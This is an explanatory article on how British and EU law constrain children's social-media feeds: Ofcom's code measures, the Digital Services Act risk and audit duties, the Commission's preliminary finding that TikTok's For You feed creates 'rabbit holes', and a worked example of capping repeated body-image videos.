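Instagram's limits for teenagers are largely Meta's own choice, so Meta can loosen many of them when it likes. Britain and the European Union now impose legal duties. In Britain, platforms should keep the most harmful categories of content out of children's recommended feeds, and either exclude other harmful categories or rank them lower. The EU requires the largest platforms to look for and reduce risks in their own systems, but it doesn't prescribe a filter.

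### Three measures for children's feeds

Under Britain's Online Safety Act, the communications regulator Ofcom writes codes of practice on how platforms can protect children. The duties took effect in July 2025. Ofcom's *Protection of Children Code of Practice for user-to-user services* uses the Act's three groups of harmful content. (The quotations below come from a consolidated draft whose pending amendments concern crisis response, not feeds.)

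| Group | What it covers | In a child's feed |
|---|---|---|
| Primary priority content | Pornography, and content that promotes suicide, self-harm or eating disorders | Exclude |
| Priority content | Abuse, hatred, serious violence, bullying, dangerous stunts and harmful substances | Exclude or give low prominence (except bullying) |
| Non-designated content | Other harmful kinds that the platform's own risk assessment identifies | Exclude or give low prominence |

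The first measure is a hard filter. If children are likely to use a service with a medium or high risk of primary priority content, its feed should leave out anything "indicated potentially to be primary priority content". The platform judges this from information it already has, such as tags, user reports, the uploader's record and its own classifiers' output. The filter no longer applies to a video if the platform's moderation process later reviews and clears it.

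The word "potentially" implies a low threshold. A senior Ofcom official called the approach "precautionary", according to *Online platforms can expect focus on algorithms under UK child safety codes* (Figueiredo, 2025). But Ofcom gives no numerical threshold, so if a classifier gives a video a score of 0.3 for promoting self-harm, the platform has to decide whether that is high enough.

The second measure lets platforms either filter out or demote content in the other two groups. Ofcom doesn't define "a low degree of prominence", so the phrase could mean tenth place or two-hundredth. Ofcom leaves bullying out of this measure, perhaps because recognising it often depends on knowing the relationship between two people.

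The third measure applies to services with more than 7 million monthly British users and a medium or high risk of at least two kinds of harmful content. Children should be able to reject a video without other users knowing. The platform should then remove it from that child's feed and make similar videos less likely to appear.

All three measures protect every British user whom the platform hasn't confirmed as an adult through a "highly effective" age check. A 15-year-old whose account lists an adult birthday would therefore get a child's feed, whereas on Instagram that teenager gets an adult's feed unless Meta's model detects that they are a minor. Adults who refuse an age check also get the restricted feed. The measures don't cover search results, so they wouldn't stop the misspelled searches that got past Instagram's filter.

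### What counts as compliance

A platform that follows the measures in the code counts as having met the related legal duties. It can use other methods, but it must then have particular regard to free expression and privacy, and keep a record of how those methods meet the duties.

Compliance therefore depends mainly on how a platform designs and runs its system, not on how much harmful content children see. Suppose 1,000 videos on a platform promote self-harm, but the platform has information suggesting this for only 400 of them. Excluding those 400 would satisfy the wording of the first measure, yet the feed could still include the other 600. Other parts of the code make this less likely. For example, Ofcom expects large services to estimate how often harmful content normally occurs, watch for unusual increases and report them to senior management.

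The Act is also weak on harm from repetition. Its duty to keep children from encountering harmful content covers only risks from the nature of the content, "rather than the fact of its dissemination". Ofcom has named posts that shame body types and posts that promote hopelessness as examples of non-designated content, but an ordinary video about someone's meals does neither. A child who sees fifty such videos in a row may be harmed in a way this duty doesn't cover. The Act's broader duty to reduce the risks a platform has identified doesn't have the same exclusion, so Ofcom may have some room to act.

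### British enforcement in 2026

In May 2026 Ofcom reported that 73% of children aged 11 to 17 had encountered harmful content within four weeks (Bir, 2026, *TikTok, YouTube 'still not safe enough' for children, warns UK watchdog*). Of those children, 35% recalled seeing it while scrolling through their feeds, or about a quarter of all children in the age group. Among secondary-school children who had seen harmful content, 53% remembered seeing some on TikTok, 36% on YouTube and 34% on Instagram. The platform figures don't account for how much time children spend on each one.

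Ofcom said TikTok and YouTube had refused to commit to significant changes. The companies pointed to existing protections, and TikTok called it "very disappointing" that Ofcom had not acknowledged them, according to MyJoyOnline's *TikTok and YouTube 'not safe enough' for kids, says Ofcom*.

On 16 July Ofcom opened a formal investigation into whether TikTok was meeting its duties to protect children. One question is whether TikTok's method of estimating age is good enough (Erkul Dayanc, *UK regulator investigates TikTok over child safety concerns*, 2026). TikTok infers age partly from how people use the app. Kate Davies, an Ofcom director, said Ofcom's guidance did not list this as an effective check (ChinaTechNews.com, *TikTok’s child safety measures*, 2026). TikTok said it was confident it complied. Opening the investigation did not mean Ofcom had found a breach.

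The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. TikTok doesn't publish its revenue, but Biometric Update's *Ofcom launches investigation into TikTok over ‘age inference’ system* cites an outside estimate of $33.6 billion for 2025, which would make the maximum about $3.4 billion. In the most serious cases, Ofcom can also ask a court to block access to a service.

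Ofcom published its first statutory *Report on content harmful to children* (2026) in October. The review found "no significant change" in the share of children who encountered harmful content during the first nine months of the duties, according to Eastern Eye's *Ofcom raises concerns over social media algorithms*. It also did not find a change in the severity of the harm that children reported, but it found less harmful content on some services, including YouTube, Pinterest and Facebook. The review period ended before spring 2026, when Ofcom increased its pressure on the platforms.

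The share of children exposed to harmful posts, such as 73%, can miss some improvements because exposure is probably very uneven. A child who used to see 40 harmful posts and now sees 20 still counts as exposed, so the share could stay the same even if the heaviest exposure fell by half. The share would be more sensitive if harmful posts reached all children at random and at the same rate. In that case, 73% would correspond to an average of 1.3 posts per child in four weeks, and halving that rate would lower the share to 48%, a drop that a decent survey could detect.

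The result also doesn't show whether the measures are ineffective or platforms haven't followed them properly. Ofcom would need to inspect the feeds and classifiers to tell which. In May, El Comercio's *Regulador británico acusa a TikTok y YouTube de no proteger suficientemente* reported that Ofcom was considering using new powers to audit platforms' algorithms and moderation in real time.

### Articles 34, 35 and 37 of the Digital Services Act

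The EU's Digital Services Act places its strictest duties on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires these services to assess their systemic risks at least once a year, and before introducing a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The risks include illegal content, damage to elections and fundamental rights, and serious harm to people's physical or mental well-being. The services must consider how their recommender systems affect each risk.

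Article 35 requires platforms to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks they find. Its examples include testing and changing recommender systems, adjusting moderation and checking users' ages. It does not set a harm score or threshold, or list subjects to keep out of a feed.

Article 37 requires an independent audit at least once a year, at the platform's expense. The auditor's opinion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless it is fully positive, the platform has a month after receiving the auditor's recommendations to report how it will carry them out or justify doing something else. Since the limit is not a fixed level of harm, auditors have to judge whether the platform's measures are effective enough.

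This approach can deal with a risk that nobody had listed, but a platform can't be sure it has done enough until the European Commission gives its view. The Commission opened its proceedings against TikTok on 19 February 2024, according to IT-Online's *European Commission calls out TikTok's 'addictive' algorithm* (2026), and published its first findings on the recommendation of repeated content more than two and a half years later.

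### What the Commission found on TikTok's feed

On 6 November 2026 the European Commission announced its preliminary view that TikTok's For You feed breaches the Digital Services Act by drawing users into "rabbit holes". *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes how the feed recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, even if the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. The Commission had published separate findings about addictive features such as endless scrolling in February, and about minors' accounts in July.

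The Commission's first objection concerns the risk assessment. TikTok had identified some of these problems itself, but the Commission believes it failed to analyse them properly. The second is that its safeguards don't work. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports three failures:

- TikTok's "dispersion" techniques, which are supposed to vary the feed, don't sufficiently reduce repetition.
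- Refreshing the feed helps only briefly.
- The "not interested" button stops working after a while.

Investigators deliberately studied videos that were legal and that TikTok's rules allowed. One official called them the "least harmful" category. They included "what I eat in a day" videos and posts from the SkinnyTok trend, which promotes thinness. The officials said such videos may be harmless individually but damaging when someone watches hundreds of them.

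The Commission's investigators obtained internal documents and data, and analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They kept their test methods secret to stop platforms from gaming them. Press reports of the findings don't include figures for how many videos on one subject a typical feed contained or how much the safeguards reduced that number. Until the Commission publishes such figures, outsiders can't judge how common the problem is.

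TikTok has also tested safeguards against repeated exposure to harmful subjects. Martin cites a Bloomberg report on an internal TikTok review of a 16-year-old's death by suicide in 2022. He had been in a control group of about 10% of users who didn't receive the safeguards. This doesn't show that the safeguards would have saved him, but it illustrates the grave risk of withholding a safety limit from a control group.

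TikTok rejected the findings. A spokesperson told Reuters that the Commission's statements were "fundamentally inaccurate" and that users had direct control over what they saw, according to Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*.

The findings are preliminary and carry no fine. TikTok can examine the evidence and reply, and the Commission will consult the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators. If the Commission confirms the breach, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The maximum fine would be about $2 billion, based on the outside estimate of $33.6 billion in turnover.

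### Why viewing time can overrule a button

According to SCL, a British association for technology lawyers, the Commission found that TikTok's algorithm gives more weight to viewing time than to users' requests to see less of something. Such a request could wear off. For example, if a ranking model added 1 to a subject's score whenever a user watched a video about it to the end, and subtracted 10 when the user tapped "not interested", watching ten more videos on the subject to the end would cancel the request.

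A girl who has watched 30 diet videos has a score of 30 for diets. One tap lowers it to 20, so diet videos keep coming. Three taps bring it to zero. But if the feed still shows her an occasional diet video and she watches ten of them, the score rises to 10, which cancels one of her taps. TikTok's real weights aren't public, but any system that keeps adding up viewing time can do this.

People may also keep watching a video because it upsets them. The Commission suggests that TikTok stop using viewing time to recommend content and rely more on what users explicitly say they want. It also suggests making the controls easier to find and use, and testing the algorithm regularly. The Straits Times' *EU tells TikTok to change ‘harmful’ For You feed* presents these as examples of possible changes, so TikTok might be able to satisfy the Commission in another way.

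Almost every video watched on a short-video app produces a viewing time, while many users seldom like or comment on anything. Without viewing time, the ranking model would have much less information about these users, and the feed would probably hold their attention less well. The Commission's suggestions, as reported, don't include an estimate of that loss. The change also wouldn't help someone who taps "like" on every diet video, because the model would still use those likes to recommend more of them.

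Britain's third measure covers the same button in weaker terms. A platform has to take negative feedback into account and make similar videos less likely to appear, but Ofcom doesn't say by how much or for how long. TikTok could argue that a button that works for a few days meets that standard.

### A limit on a sequence of videos

If the harm comes from repetition, a score for a single video can't capture it, so the platform has to count what the user has already seen. The tenth diet video may be identical in tone to the first. A classifier that examines each video separately then gives them the same score, and a hard filter keeps or removes both.

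One possible rule is a cap of two body-image videos in any 20. In this invented example, a ranking model chooses from eight body-image videos, each with a predicted engagement of 10, and plenty of videos on other subjects, each with 9. The classifier gives each body-image video a harm score of 0.10 and the others zero. The table shows the next 20 videos under different rules.

| Rule | Body-image videos | Total predicted engagement |
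|---|---|---|
| No limit | 8 | 188 |
| Filter at 0.25 | 8 | 188 |
| Filter at 0.05 | 0 | 180 |
| Penalty with λ = 5 | 8 | 188 |
| Penalty with λ = 20 | 0 | 180 |
| At most 2 in any 20 | 2 | 182 |

Because the eight videos have the same scores, the filter and the penalty each remove either all of them or none. The cap removes six and reduces predicted engagement by about 3%. It changes nothing for a user whose feed would contain only one body-image video in 20.

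To enforce the cap, the platform counts how many of the previous 19 videos are about body image before filling each place. If there are already two, it skips to the highest-ranked video on another subject. This applies the constraint on total harm from the three-post example to a moving window instead of a single screen.

The 20-video window has to move forward with each video. If the platform only checked separate blocks of 20, it could show body-image videos in places 19, 20, 21 and 22. With a moving window, a user who sees them in places 19 and 20 can't see another until place 39. The platform also has to keep the count when the user refreshes the feed or closes the app. Otherwise, the user could see two more straight away after reopening it.

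Even so, a cap of two in 20 may be too high. Someone who watches 200 videos a day could see 20 about body image, almost as many as the 21 that Meta's figures imply for teenagers who often felt bad about their bodies. For those teenagers, the cap would break up long runs of such videos but barely reduce the average number they see. A cap of one in 20 would roughly halve that number. A heavy user who watches 1,000 videos a day could still see 100 under the two-in-20 cap, so a platform might need a daily limit as well.

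The platform also has to decide what counts as one subject. Separate caps of two videos each for sadness, isolation and body image would allow six distressing videos in 20. A joint cap would prevent this, but a joke about being single would then count the same as a video about severe depression.

As with a daily cap, videos that the classifier misses don't count towards the limit. Wrong flags do less damage than they would under a filter, because a recovery story that the classifier mistakes for a body-image video may appear later instead of being permanently excluded.

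Neither the British code nor the Digital Services Act sets a cap like this. A British platform could use one to give content low prominence, and TikTok could offer one to the Commission as a mitigation measure. The figure of two is an illustration, and a platform would have to find the right number by experiment.

### The free-expression objection

The main worry is that these duties encourage platforms to hide lawful posts. A British platform can be fined for recommending a child a video that promotes self-harm, but it risks much less by hiding a recovery story that a classifier labels "potentially" harmful. Classifiers often confuse the two, and an author may never find out that their post has disappeared from feeds.

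Ofcom replies that the code has safeguards. Adults who pass an age check keep their normal feeds, and a post returns once the moderation process has cleared it. Ofcom also lists authors' appeals as a safeguard for the measure that makes posts less prominent. For the measure that excludes posts outright, it lists appeals about age and complaints about free expression, but not authors' appeals about their content, even though hiding a post completely affects the author more. A platform that follows a measure and its safeguards counts as having met the Act's free-expression duties, so it has little legal reason to check how many harmless posts it hides.

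In Europe, Article 34 names freedom of expression among the rights that platforms must consider when they assess risks. Over-moderation can therefore be a systemic risk too, and Article 35 requires platforms to pay particular attention to how their countermeasures affect fundamental rights. Commission officials stressed that the TikTok case was not about removing content. Users could still post diet videos and search for them.

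That answers the charge of deletion better than the charge of interference. The Commission must judge the subjects of videos to conclude that a run about sadness is dangerous while a run about football is not. A ban on using viewing time to rank videos avoids this because it applies equally to every subject. A cap on body-image videos still involves judging a subject, although it hides far less than a filter would.

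The American government has criticised the EU's rules for technology companies as censorship and threatened tariffs, according to PPC Land's *Brussels targets TikTok's scroll trap with landmark DSA case*. In Britain, Meta, TikTok and X are challenging Ofcom's powers in court, and Ofcom has warned that it risks being "absolutely clobbered legally", as Eastern Eye reported.

Platforms have made the free-speech argument most fully in American courts. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case brought by trade groups for internet companies, the Supreme Court held that a platform engages in protected expression when it selects and orders posts by its own content standards. But the court left open whether the same protection covers a feed that responds only to users' behaviour. In 2025 a federal appeals court refused to block most of a California law restricting personalised feeds for minors, partly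 on the grounds that an algorithm may or may not be expressive, depending on how it works.

These rulings don't bind Ofcom or the Commission, but they suggest which kinds of limit would be easier to defend in the United States. A rule against using viewing time to rank videos concerns users' behaviour, so it comes closer to the question the Supreme Court left open. A legal cap on videos about body image would restrict them because of their subject, and American courts usually examine such restrictions much more strictly.

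The Commission has already proposed a law that would regulate the signals platforms use to recommend content, rather than the subjects of that content. Its KIDS Act, introduced in September 2026, would bar platforms from relying only on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. Officials told reporters, including Martin, that the TikTok investigation had directly inspired this provision.
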